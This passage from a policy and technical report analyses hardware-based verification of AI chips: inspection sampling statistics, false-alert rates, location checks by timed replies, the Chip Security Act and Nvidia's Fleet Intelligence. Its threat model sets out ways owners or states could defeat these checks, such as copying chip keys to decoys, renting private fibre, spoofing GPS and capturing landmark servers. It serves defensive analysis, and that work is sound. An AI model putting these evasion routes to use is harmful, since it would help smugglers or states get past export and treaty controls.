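Detection can make up for weak physical protection. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier calculation for fingerprint inspections. If someone has altered a share *p* of the chips, the chance that a random sample of *s* chips includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*s*</sup>

When *p* is 1 per cent, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one affected chip, as in the earlier back-door example. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of the total.

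The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, commonly plans its sampling for a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of detection. At *p* = 1 per cent, reaching these levels would take 23, 69 and 230 checks respectively.

The adversary, however, chooses *p*. If the forbidden activity needs only 100 altered chips in a million, inspectors need about 30,000 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. For the 40 bridges, they need more than 70,000. But if a tip-off or an odd power reading leads them to suspect the right cluster of 5,120 chips, about 370 checks are enough.

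All these figures assume that inspectors always recognise tampering in the chips they check. The IAEA separates the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of identifying it as defective, and inspectors must do both to detect it. If they recognise an altered chip with probability *r*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *pr*)<sup>*s*</sup>. With *r* at 50 per cent, 300 checks give a 78 per cent chance of detection, and restoring the chance to 95 per cent takes about 600 checks. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, calculations for yes-or-no tests, such as checking a seal, often assume no mistakes for simplicity.

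That assumption is risky for chips. Shavit expects most hardware attacks to cause physical damage that would be nearly impossible to hide from an inspector. This seems right for circuit editing, but the TEE.fail attack intercepts data on the memory connection and may leave the processor unmarked. If no inspector can recognise an attack, *r* is zero and inspecting a larger sample doesn't help.

The owner must not be able to influence which chips are inspected. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors arrive at short notice and name the chips they want to see by their unique identifiers. In Shavit's version, the inspector checks the chip's serial number, then its logs and then its security features. Owners who don't want inspectors in their buildings could send the chips to a neutral site.

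Serial numbers are a weak point in this procedure because owners can swap labels, as the conspirators in the Supermicro case allegedly did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests securing each identity with a private key or a physically unclonable function instead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that chips also log when they are switched on and off and that owners explain the gaps, since many attacks require switching the chip off first.

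### When most alerts are false

Automatic checks can cover every chip, but they create a different problem. Suppose that 100 chips out of a million have been diverted. A check detects 80 per cent of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the honest ones:

- True alerts: 100 × 0.8 = 80
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are true: 80/1,080 ≈ 7 per cent

The check correctly clears 99.9 per cent of honest chips, but about 93 per cent of its alerts are false because honest chips outnumber diverted ones by almost 10,000 to one. If the verifier runs the check daily and the errors are random, it will get about 1,000 false alerts a day.

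A false-alarm probability that suits a small number of facilities can be useless for a large number of chips. The IAEA generally sets this probability low for its statistical tests of nuclear accounts, for example at 1 per cent, to limit how many discrepancies it has to investigate. If a million chips were tested separately at 1 per cent, there would be about 10,000 false alerts, and fewer than one alert in a hundred would be true.

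A second check on the flagged chips helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first. With the same error rates, it would confirm 64 of the 80 diverted chips and only about one that had not been diverted. Detection would fall from 80 per cent to 64, but almost every remaining alert would be correct. In practice the errors may not be independent, because a faulty sensor or a slow network connection could easily make a chip fail both checks.

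Chips also tend to be diverted in groups, so the verifier can look for clusters of alerts. If the million chips belong to 1,000 owners with 1,000 each, random errors would give each owner about one false alert. An owner with 80 alerts would stand out.

The verifier's response to an alert should depend on how likely the alert is to be true. If the likelihood is 7 per cent, an automatic shutdown would stop about 1,000 undiverted chips to catch 80 diverted ones, but asking for an explanation would do little harm. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings in general: requests for clarification and focused investigations, then more intrusive checks, then temporary pauses of a cluster or partial penalties.

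### The nuclear standard

Ansari proposes a standard of protection that depends on the adversary. For commercial firms and non-state groups, evading the mechanism should cost more than complying with it. For states, tampering should leave evidence that a verifier can find by inspecting chips, cutting some open or comparing them with a registry. Ansari's model is the IAEA, which aims to deter states through the risk of early detection and does not promise absolute assurance.

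Both halves of this standard fit into the cost test. Let *d* be the chance of detection and *P* the penalty that would follow. The attack then pays when

*n*(*V* − *c*) > *F* + *dP*

With the original numbers, a 90 per cent chance of a $500 million penalty raises the break-even point from 4,000 chips to 22,000. Tamper evidence can therefore protect as well as a much stronger chip, as long as someone inspects the chips and someone can impose the penalty. CNAS (2024) proposes introducing firmware licences first on exports to places with a high risk of diversion, and considers tamper evidence a promising and relatively feasible next step.

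The IAEA's practice is also a useful model for setting numerical targets. It defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, 8 kilograms for plutonium, as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It also estimates how long it would take to turn the material into weapon components: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for used reactor fuel. The IAEA uses these times to decide how soon it must detect a loss.

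For chips, the comparable figures would be how many unlocked chips are enough to matter and how long they would take to complete a forbidden training run. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips at full speed reached 10<sup>25</sup> operations in just under 12 days. A verifier who inspected once a month might find the evidence only after the run had finished.

Negotiators should not treat the nuclear figures as a proven minimum. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that an advisory group recommended the IAEA's detection goals in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements. The IAEA calls the strength of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

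Ansari points out limits to the comparison with the nuclear system. Border guards can detect nuclear material because it is radioactive, but chips give off no such signal. The nuclear system took decades to build and still has gaps. A trained model is a file, so a state caught late can lose its chips and still keep the models it trained on them.

### A state that doesn't hide

Ansari's standard for states, like Shavit's inspection scheme, is meant for covert adversaries. When a state openly leaves the agreement, everyone knows about the violation, so the probability of detection, *d*, is already 1 and better inspections can't increase the expected penalty.

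North Korea's nuclear programme is such a case. The country expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006, while other governments were well aware of what was happening.

Baker and colleagues list possible penalties for breaking the agreement, including sanctions, export controls, breaking it in return, and cyber or military attacks. These would harm both sides, so ideally the threat alone would be enough. If the threat fails, tamper evidence adds no further protection, and only the penalty itself and the physical difficulty of unlocking the chips remain.

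Physical protection can still delay a state that could eventually unlock every chip. In the earlier example, 100 teams that each unlock one chip a week would have about 2,600 working chips after six months. The protection would be sufficient if other countries could agree on a response within that time and 2,600 chips were too few to do serious harm. If the chips shared a software flaw, however, the state might have all of them running within days.

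A treaty therefore needs a second standard for open departures, stated as a number of chips unlocked per month. Negotiators could reasonably accept Ansari's standard alone if they thought an open departure unlikely, but they should record the possibility of one as a residual risk.

### The copy-protection objection

Rohlf (2024) compares hardware-enabled mechanisms to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that stops people from copying films and games. In both cases the customer has the device and may want to defeat its protections. Rohlf argues that such a mechanism "must be near perfect to provide long term value". A state will probably extract the firmware and search it for flaws, and may steal the source code from the developers. Flaws are also harder to fix than usual, because the adversary can refuse updates.

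Supporters of these mechanisms sometimes point to the iPhone's security chip, which has held up well in recent years. Rohlf replies that getting around an export control is worth far more than unlocking a phone, so attackers will invest far more in it.

The best reply is that the mechanism may not have to be perfect if attacks remain expensive at scale. Rohlf's own argument partly supports this. Rohlf contrasts a software flaw that opens every device cheaply, so that *c* is near zero, with a design in which the attacker must extract a unique key from each device using custom equipment. Rohlf accepts that attacking the second design could cost much more, which could raise *c* above *V*.

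Using several chip designs would also help because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, an attacker who defeats one design can then attack only a fraction of all chips. If an owner's 10,000 chips were spread evenly over five designs, and each design needed its own $100 million attack, each attack would work on only 2,000 chips, half the number needed to break even in the original example.

Films and chips also differ in how much an attacker gains from one success. Someone who breaks the protection on one disc can give the film to everybody, but an unlocked chip provides computing power only to whoever has it, so a buyer who wants the computing power of 10,000 chips needs 10,000 unlocked chips.

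The DRM comparison becomes stronger again if the rule is meant to keep a dangerous model from existing, because the model can be copied like a film. The earlier run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations used 1,160 H100s. At the original costs, unlocking that many chips would take about $106 million, more than the $35 million they would bring in at $30,000 each. But if the finished model were worth $1 billion to its owner, the attack would be profitable unless the cost of unlocking each chip rose from $5,000 to about $776,000.

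## A threat model for verifying where exported AI chips are

Location verification is simple enough to work through as a complete threat model. As suggested earlier for an export rule, the goal can be to detect, within 30 days and with 90 per cent probability, that more than 100 chips from a shipment have left the approved country. The model should also include the owner's goals, which are that a compliant chip rarely fails the check and that the verifier learns only roughly where the chip is.

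To enforce an export rule, the verifier only needs to show that a chip is not in a restricted country; it does not have to find a missing chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, separates this task from the broader problem of locating a chip anywhere in the world. Owners have fewer ways to cheat in the narrower task.

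### Choosing a method

CSET judged the possible methods by four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The methods included GPS, estimates from internet connections, timed replies, inventory software, and inspections in person, by video or by post. Only timed replies and in-person inspections met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

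Security needs to be judged separately from accuracy. GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but the chip has to work out its own position and report it, and IAPS cites researchers who fooled GPS receivers with about $200 of equipment. Satellite signals also have trouble reaching chips inside a data centre. Timing the chip's replies is much less precise, but it relies on the speed of light, which the owner cannot change.

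Timed replies are also cheap. IAPS very roughly estimated that a landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and that several dozen would cover the world. For 36 servers over three years, that comes to $270,000 to $810,000. This excludes the cost of staff to follow up suspicious results. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, as extremely constrained.

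CSET calls the cost of a full system feasible but "non-trivial". Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's three authors, told Tavenner in an October 2026 interview (*Should We Track AI Chips?*) that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up the leads, because a timed reply can show that something is wrong but not who did it.

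Despite this result, CSET thinks location checks have neglected shortcomings that limit their net value. The checks would make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise says it is impossible to know exactly how much smuggling this would deter. They are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to CSET figures in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify a country, but not a particular data centre.

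### What a quick reply proves

The check adds a timer to the identity exchange described at the start:

1. A landmark server, in a place that the verifier knows, starts a timer and sends the chip a nonce.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends the answer back.
3. The server stops the timer after a time *t* and checks the signature.
4. The signal has gone to the chip and back, so the chip is at most *d* = *vt*/2 away, where *v* is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled.
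5. If every restricted place is further away than *d*, the chip passes.

Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second in a vacuum. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. Light travels at about two-thirds of that speed in optical fibre, so the chip is within 1,000 km if the signal had to use fibre.

A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is, because the chip could be far away or nearby on a congested network. Failing the check therefore means only that nobody has shown the chip to be outside the restricted country.

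The verifier can send many requests and use the fastest reply. Congestion and detours only add time, so a single quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign, and each millisecond of signing adds 150 km to the vacuum limit. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but then an owner who found a way to sign faster could keep the chip further away than the result suggests.

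### Three possible cut-offs

IAPS works through an example with real network delays. A Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. The average one-way delay is 4.665 milliseconds, which at fibre speed puts the chip within 933 km of the server and rules out China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the delay rises to 24.24 milliseconds. The chip could then be up to 4,848 km from the server, so it fails the location check.

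If the verifier uses the speed of light in a vacuum, the distance limit for the honest chip in Tokyo rises to about 1,400 km. That limit doesn't rule out Shanghai, which is about 1,360 km from Osaka. The table compares three cut-offs for a reply to the Osaka server. The third, 30 milliseconds, is an invented figure for a verifier who notices that replies from Shanghai normally take about 48 milliseconds.

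| Longest round trip allowed | What it assumes | What could beat it from Shanghai | Does the Tokyo chip pass at 9.3 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 ms | Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum | Nothing | No |
| 13.6 ms | The signal travels in fibre | A radio or laser link over most of the route | Yes |
| 30 ms | The signal takes a typical internet route | A private fibre line | Yes |

Only the first cut-off is secure against every adversary, because it doesn't depend on the equipment they own, but many honest owners' chips fail it. IAPS thought, from some experiments with real delays, that they might fail in more than half of cases. Adding servers would help. With one in Tokyo, the chip in the example would probably pass easily.

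The third cut-off is weak because ordinary internet delay depends more on routing than on distance. IAPS found that a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than a round trip from Seoul to Bratislava, even though Bratislava is nine times as far away. An owner with a better connection than the verifier expects can therefore seem much closer than it is.

A better connection is not expensive. Companies rent out dark fibre, spare cable that carries no other traffic. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad, in Russia, to Gdansk, in Poland, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Even at the higher price, a year's rent is about $1.4 million, which the gain from 47 chips would cover at the illustrative $30,000 per chip used earlier.

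The fibre cut-off seems reasonable against smugglers. Smugglers would need a fast radio or satellite link to beat it, and IAPS thinks converting the signal at each end might use up the time saved. A treaty verifier facing a state should use the vacuum cut-off and pay for the extra servers.

A nearby border can make either choice impractical. Gdansk is about 100 km from Kaliningrad, so a chip in Gdansk would have to answer a local server within 0.67 milliseconds to show that it isn't in Kaliningrad, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. If signing the nonce took longer than that, no chip in the city would pass, and the verifier would have to send inspectors. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao, in China, so a chip in Seoul would have 4 milliseconds to answer.

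### The threat model

The table applies the earlier steps to a location check for exported chips, with the goal set out above.

| Attack class | Asset at risk | Likely adversary | Main defences | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a chip's key to a decoy | Device private key | States, or owners who can hire specialists | A different key in each chip; a chip registry; fingerprinting | Someone finds a cheap way to extract keys |
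| Shortening the reply time | Timing | Owners with fast private connections | A cut-off that uses the speed of light | Radio links, if the cut-off assumes fibre |
| Lengthening the reply time | Timing | Any owner | Treating a slow reply as unproven | Honest chips with slow connections look the same |
| Taking over a landmark server | Landmark servers | States, hackers and corrupt staff | Hardened servers; agreement between separate operators | A state controls several servers near its border |
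| Keeping chips silent | Availability of reports | Any owner | A deadline for replies, then an inspection | The chips still work after they disappear |
| Selling chips on | Chip registry | Smugglers with front companies | One body that follows each chip through every sale | A buyer with a false identity |
| Using the check to spy | Owner's freedom from surveillance | The verifier, or a hacker | Reporting only whether a chip passed | The registry shows who has chips and where |

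### Copied keys

An owner who extracts a chip's private key can put the key in a decoy in Malaysia, ship the real chip to China and pass every check. The separate keys and registry described earlier only force the owner to repeat the extraction for every chip it moves.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising the chip by its physical quirks, so that a stolen key is useless. Two GPUs of the same model are never quite identical, and the differences affect the order in which their processors finish a task. In the test program, processors across the GPU compete to add one to a shared counter, and each records the number it read. A starting number called a seed sets random delays, so each seed gives the same GPU a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it. Later, a landmark server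 would send the chip one of those seeds that had not been used before and compare the answer with the recorded fingerprint.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud service. They ran the program ten times per GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. Eight of every ten runs served as the manufacturer's record and the other two as later checks. A single run identified the correct GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. When they ran the program twice and kept the better match, accuracy rose to 100 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 98.5 to 100).

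This result is promising, but the test was small. Telling 24 GPUs apart is much easier than telling 100,000 apart, and an owner with a very large stock could look for a chip that resembles the one it wants to move. Tee and Happel add that nobody has yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same after shipping or restarts, or at different temperatures. Nobody has ruled out that an adversary could simulate the chip quickly enough to answer without it.

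The running time may be a bigger difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the verifier is trying to measure delays of milliseconds. If the real chip is in Shanghai and a computer in Osaka forwards each seed to it, the usual round trip of 48 milliseconds is only 1.7 per cent of the running time. The owner could hide this delay by making the program run 1.7 per cent faster, perhaps by raising the chip's clock speed. To keep the error in distance below 150 km, the verifier would have to know the fastest possible running time to within a millisecond, or about 0.03 per cent.

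The stored fingerprints would be a new asset to protect. Weekly checks over three years use 156 seeds, and with eight runs per seed, the manufacturer would need about an hour to record each chip. Anyone who stole those records could program a decoy with the right answers. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an adversary can't be sure which one will come next. That should help, but each program would need its own set of secret records.

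### Altered timing and captured servers

If the verifier tries to estimate exactly where a chip is, owners can mislead it by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS cites experiments in which such delays moved the estimate by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. The delays don't work if the verifier only checks whether replies arrive within a fixed time, because extra delay can't make a chip appear closer and can only make it fail the check.

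A captured landmark server is more dangerous, because the chip signs the nonce but only the server reports how long the reply took. IAPS cites work in which an adversary who controlled a third of the servers shifted a chip's estimated position by about 700 km. If a single reply faster than a fixed cut-off is enough to clear a chip, one captured server could clear it anywhere by falsely reporting a reply time of 2 milliseconds.

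The verifier could require the chip to reply quickly to two servers run by different operators, and could also compare the reply times. Suppose a server in Osaka reports a reply in 2 milliseconds, and signals between Osaka and Tokyo take about 9. A server in Tokyo should then receive the chip's reply in roughly 11 milliseconds. If it always takes 50, either the network is behaving unusually or the Osaka server is reporting a false time, and an inspector should find out which.

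Servers close to the chips give tighter limits on where the chips could be, but servers in or near a hostile country are easier for its agents to reach. CSET recommends that a trusted third party, certified by BIS, run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This would protect against a chip company that preferred not to discover its customers' smuggling, but foreign agents could still break into the servers.

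### Chips that don't answer

An owner can defeat the timer by disconnecting the chip. Chips also send no signal when they are in transit, in a warehouse, under repair or in an air-gapped data centre, which has no outside connection.

A chip's failure to reply is still a useful lead. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 exported chips don't reply (an invented figure), and that 2,400 of those 5,000 have gone to China, the number in the CNAS smuggling case. Inspectors choosing at random from all 100,000 would have to look for about 120 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, but only five if they chose from the chips that didn't reply. This is probably the best argument for combining timed replies with inspections.

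In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill of the same name, points out that the bill allows on-site audits in place of remote checks at air-gapped sites. The exception is necessary because some government and corporate networks have good reasons to stay disconnected. But a smuggler could also claim to be air-gapped, so these sites would need surprise inspections more than any others.

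A bigger weakness is that the chip keeps working even if its owner doesn't answer the location check. Once the chip is in China, its new owner loses nothing by staying silent, so BIS can only threaten the last owner it can reach.

### Chips that change hands

That owner may be hard to identify. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. If every company reports only on its own chips, a reseller can truthfully say it sold them, and the front company that bought them can shut down.

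CSET therefore wants a single body to know where each chip should be and to check that it is there, however often the chip is sold. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CNAS (2025) suggested that BIS require companies to notify it of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership.

The registry of approved locations then becomes as important as the timing. A timed reply from Thailand raises no suspicion if the registry lists the chip there. A smuggler who could enter a false transfer in the registry would not need to tamper with the chip, at least until it reached a restricted country.

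### What the Chip Security Act requires

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. The committee text of March 2026, which Rehman quotes, requires a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. But the duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and only to techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the day the law takes effect. Timed replies would probably qualify, but fingerprinting probably would not.

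The bill would let the Commerce Department choose between timed replies and on-site audits. Rehman objects that the bill calls the audits "periodic" rather than random or short-notice, so an owner could prepare for them. In the CNAS case, the smuggler set up the chips for inspectors to see and then moved them. A periodic audit might have found all 2,400 in place, but a weekly timed check would have shown within days that they had moved or stopped replying.

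Supporters and critics disagree about whether the bill would put kill switches in chips. One clause states that nothing in the bill should be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This contradicts the charge that the law would force Nvidia to build a kill switch, and it means the mandatory part is purely monitoring. The CAIS Action Fund quotes this clause and says that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause is weaker than that, and a company could apparently still add one voluntarily.

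The bill is now close to becoming law. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the House text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, includes it. Negotiators may have changed the committee's wording. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported the next day that the House text still had to go through the House Rules Committee and a final vote in both chambers.

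### Can the industry comply?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association raised doubts about feasibility that are hard to reconcile with Representative Foster's account of what Nvidia told him. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia's staff responded, "yeah, of course we can do this." The account comes from one politician who supports the bill, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

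Both statements could be true, because they may refer to different adversaries. Getting an honest customer's chip to answer a timed message is mostly a software problem, and IAPS thought in 2024 that it was feasible in the near future. Making the answer trustworthy when a state has the chip is an unsolved research problem. The bill's phrase "reliable verification" does not specify the adversary.

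The March text gives the Commerce Department a one-year deadline. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated timed tracking as highly feasible in 2025 but allowed two to four years for it. A partial system within a year seems realistic, since Nvidia already has one.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips across data centres. The tool estimates location from data about the servers and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

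On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" providers outside the US, newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, to use the tool. It lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia will continue its own checks at customers' sites. According to Voltgrid News, the company gave no start date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

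The requirement covers the kind of customer it is meant for, such as Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud firm with about 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for. If all its chips had needed to report regularly, the discrepancy would have been visible much sooner.

It has obvious gaps, though. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, probably at most one or two per cent of the world's AI chips. A front company that buys servers without claiming to be a cloud provider may fall outside the rule. Nvidia also designs the chips, sells them and runs the tool, a conflict of interest that CSET's third party is meant to avoid. The announcement does not specify a cut-off for delays, so outsiders cannot tell whether a private fibre line would defeat the tool.

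### Which adversaries would these measures stop?

Any of these measures would probably deter a company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia and has no plan to cheat on a large scale. IAPS similarly judges that even an insecure check may be enough to deter owners it calls minimally adversarial, because they would have so much to lose if caught.

Organised smugglers are the most important case. They know how to use front companies and swap serial numbers, but nobody has shown that they can extract keys from chips. A timed check with a registry would expose each front company soon after its chips stopped responding. Smugglers could respond by setting up more front companies and replacing them faster. That would raise their costs and give investigators more leads, but it would not end the trade.

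None of the measures would stop a buyer in China who already has the chips from using them. The March text does not require a chip to stop working when it fails the check, and Nvidia says nothing about disabling chips that leave their approved location. The measures would hurt such a buyer only by raising prices and making supply less reliable.

A state could copy keys, rent private lines or capture servers. It could also ignore the checks, since it may not care who knows that it has the chips. IAPS expects location checks to make evasion somewhat harder even for a state, because a state that wanted to hide its chips would have to keep their false locations consistent all the time. This benefit is modest, and a treaty should not depend on it.

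### The wider disagreement

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is not feasible at scale and that a location means little without context. The first claim now looks too strong, given the low cost of landmark servers and the number of chips already in Nvidia's system. The second is right. In the article's example, a GPU in Singapore could be serving a US company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is the remote-use problem discussed earlier, which a timed reply does not address.

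Supporters of location checks argue that they would help even if some smugglers evaded them. IAPS compares an imperfect check to a spam filter, which is worth having even though skilled senders get past it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* likewise presents the checks as a way for regulators to direct limited enforcement resources to suspicious cases. The comparison with spam works for smuggling because every chip stopped is a gain, but it would not work for a rule meant to prevent a harm that a few thousand missing chips could cause.

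Supporters should also be careful about following the CAIS Action Fund in calling the technology proven. Engineers have measured network delays for decades, but the academic work behind these methods mostly assumed that the deceiver was a cloud company saving money by moving customers' data abroad, rather than a smuggler who could make hundreds of millions of dollars. Before BIS makes one method compulsory, it could hire a team to try to smuggle test chips without that method detecting them. CSET's proposed rollout would allow this, since companies would begin with their preferred methods and BIS would decide after a testing period whether to impose a single one.

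## What a threat model cannot settle and what must follow it

The threat model for location checks covers seven kinds of attack, but everything in it is a prediction. BIS could adopt every defence in it and still not know whether the check would detect 100 missing chips within 30 days. To find out, someone has to build the system, attack it and run it on real chips. The threat model has to come first, because otherwise the testers wouldn't know which attacks to try or what counts as a failure.

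### Attacks that nobody listed

Analysts can only assess the attacks they have thought of. Checklists help, and one recent experiment indicates roughly how much. *ATLAS* (Tashdid, Tasnia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write a short threat model for every hardware weakness in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue. The system then looked for those weaknesses in chip designs with known flaws, taken from a hacking competition. It identified 39 of the 48 flaws, and for 33 of those it also wrote a correct formal property, which is a precise statement that software can try to prove or disprove.

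Nine weaknesses therefore never reached the list, and six more were listed but never tested. All 48 were of kinds the catalogue already described. It would have had no entry for a new kind of attack.

A completed checklist does not prove that a design is secure, though people often treat it as proof. A designer who has worked through all six STRIDE categories may still have missed threats in each one.

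Two teams working separately can estimate roughly how many threats they have both missed. Suppose one team lists 40 threats, the other lists 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. If it found 60 per cent of all the threats, there are about 30/0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists together cover 46, so both teams missed about four. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate for threats is usually too low, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

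### Attacks ruled out of scope

A threat model also contains untested assumptions, such as the honesty of a landmark server's operators. Some exclusions are unavoidable, but it is a mistake to declare an attack out of scope because the defence can't stop it. The reason for an exclusion should be that no listed adversary could carry out the attack, or that another named defence covers it. An attack that is too difficult to prevent is a residual risk and should be listed in the residual risk column. The exclusions in AMD's and Intel's threat models were reasonable for cloud customers, but a treaty verifier who copied them would leave the chip's owner off the list of adversaries.

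*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) is unusually clear about the limits of its guarantees. It proposes counters inside an AI chip that detect bit-flip attacks, in which someone corrupts a model by changing a few of the bits that store its weights. In an earlier experiment that it cites, changing 13 of 93 million bits cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

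The section "Limitations under weaker threat models" lists what would defeat the counters. An attacker who took over the trusted firmware could reconfigure them. A back door added during design or manufacture could bypass any monitor on the chip, and physical probing is outside the threat model. The design might therefore protect an owner from outsiders, but it could not police the owner.

### An adversary chosen to fit the defence

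Threat models rarely give probabilities, so designers have a lot of freedom in choosing the adversary. If an enclosure costs about $10 million to break, designers may be tempted to assume an attacker with $5 million, which would make the enclosure secure under their threat model.

Petrie avoids the most serious form of this problem by naming two adversaries, including a state that the off-switch may not withstand. It would be safer if the verifier chose the adversary before seeing the design.

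Deciding whether to add a defence may not require an exact probability of a successful attack. Suppose the defence costs $20 million and a successful attack would do $500 million of harm (both figures are invented). The defence is worth buying if it lowers the chance of a successful attack by more than 4 percentage points. People who disagree widely about that chance might still agree on whether the defence would lower it by that much.

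### The design and the device as built

Engineers can also fail to build what the threat model describes. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for flaws in three open-source roots of trust: Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. Every agent that searched or reviewed the code received a threat model of at most 90 lines. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown security bugs. These include missing backup protections, so not all 64 would give an attacker a way in.

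These projects already had their own threat models, but the code did not always follow them. In one bug found earlier, Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was authorized to send them. The bug caused no crash, so an ordinary test could easily have missed it.

The short threat models helped because secure code can look strange to someone who doesn't know its purpose. OpenTitan stores "true" and "false" as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1D4 instead of 1 and 0. The two values differ in eight bits, so an attacker who flips a single bit cannot turn one into the other. A reviewer who didn't know that the threat model included fault attacks might call this needlessly complicated and remove it.

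The gap can also lie between two versions of a design. Rahaman and colleagues report that their monitor detected up to 98 per cent of attacks on image models and between 74 and 95 per cent on language models, while adding less than 4 per cent to the chip's area. But the detection rates come from software that imitated the counters on an ordinary GPU, with three programs voting on each result, while the area figure comes from a circuit design for a much smaller detector. The researchers disclose this, but anyone who quotes the two figures together is describing a device that nobody has tested.

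Designs also change after the threat model is finished, and many teams never go back to it. If a government started using location reports to shut chips down, the old threat model would have no entry for a false report that stops an honest owner's work.

### From a threat to a pass criterion

Replay is a good threat to follow all the way to a test, because the nonce in the basic identity check appears to solve it. For a system that checks chips' reports, the steps are:

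1. The threat is that an owner saves a good report and sends it again later, after changing the software.
2. The requirement is that the verifier accepts a report only if it contains the nonce issued for the current session.
3. To test this, somebody requests a report and submits it in its own session, then opens a new session and submits exactly the same report again.
4. The system passes if it accepts the report the first time and rejects it the second time.

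Both halves of the pass criterion are necessary. A verifier that rejected everything would pass a test that only used replayed reports.

*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes real software that failed this test. Project Veraison is an open-source project for building verifiers. One of its reference schemes checked the signature and the software measurements but never compared the report's nonce with the one it had issued, so it approved replayed reports. The scheme also repeated a nonce in its results, which made it look as though the check had taken place. The fix was one changed line and a short policy rule. Afterwards, the same report passed in its own session and failed when replayed.

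An analyst who looked only at the design would have marked replay as solved.

Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, show how a list of assets can lead to tests of a chip. They used an AI system to examine one module of an open-source Nvidia accelerator. The module receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the chip. The assets included the contents of the requests and the logic that decides where they go. Nothing in a request's 50-bit packet identifies the sender's privileges, so the threat was that an untrusted program could reconfigure the chip. Five tests based on this threat sent 31 requests in simulation. The module accepted all 31, and the testers saw 30 arrive at other parts of the chip.

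Those 30 violations amount to one finding, since a module that never checks privileges lets every request through. Hasan and colleagues limit their conclusion to this module because a complete chip might filter requests before they reach it, so the next test would have to cover the complete chip.

### The steps after the threat model

| Step | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
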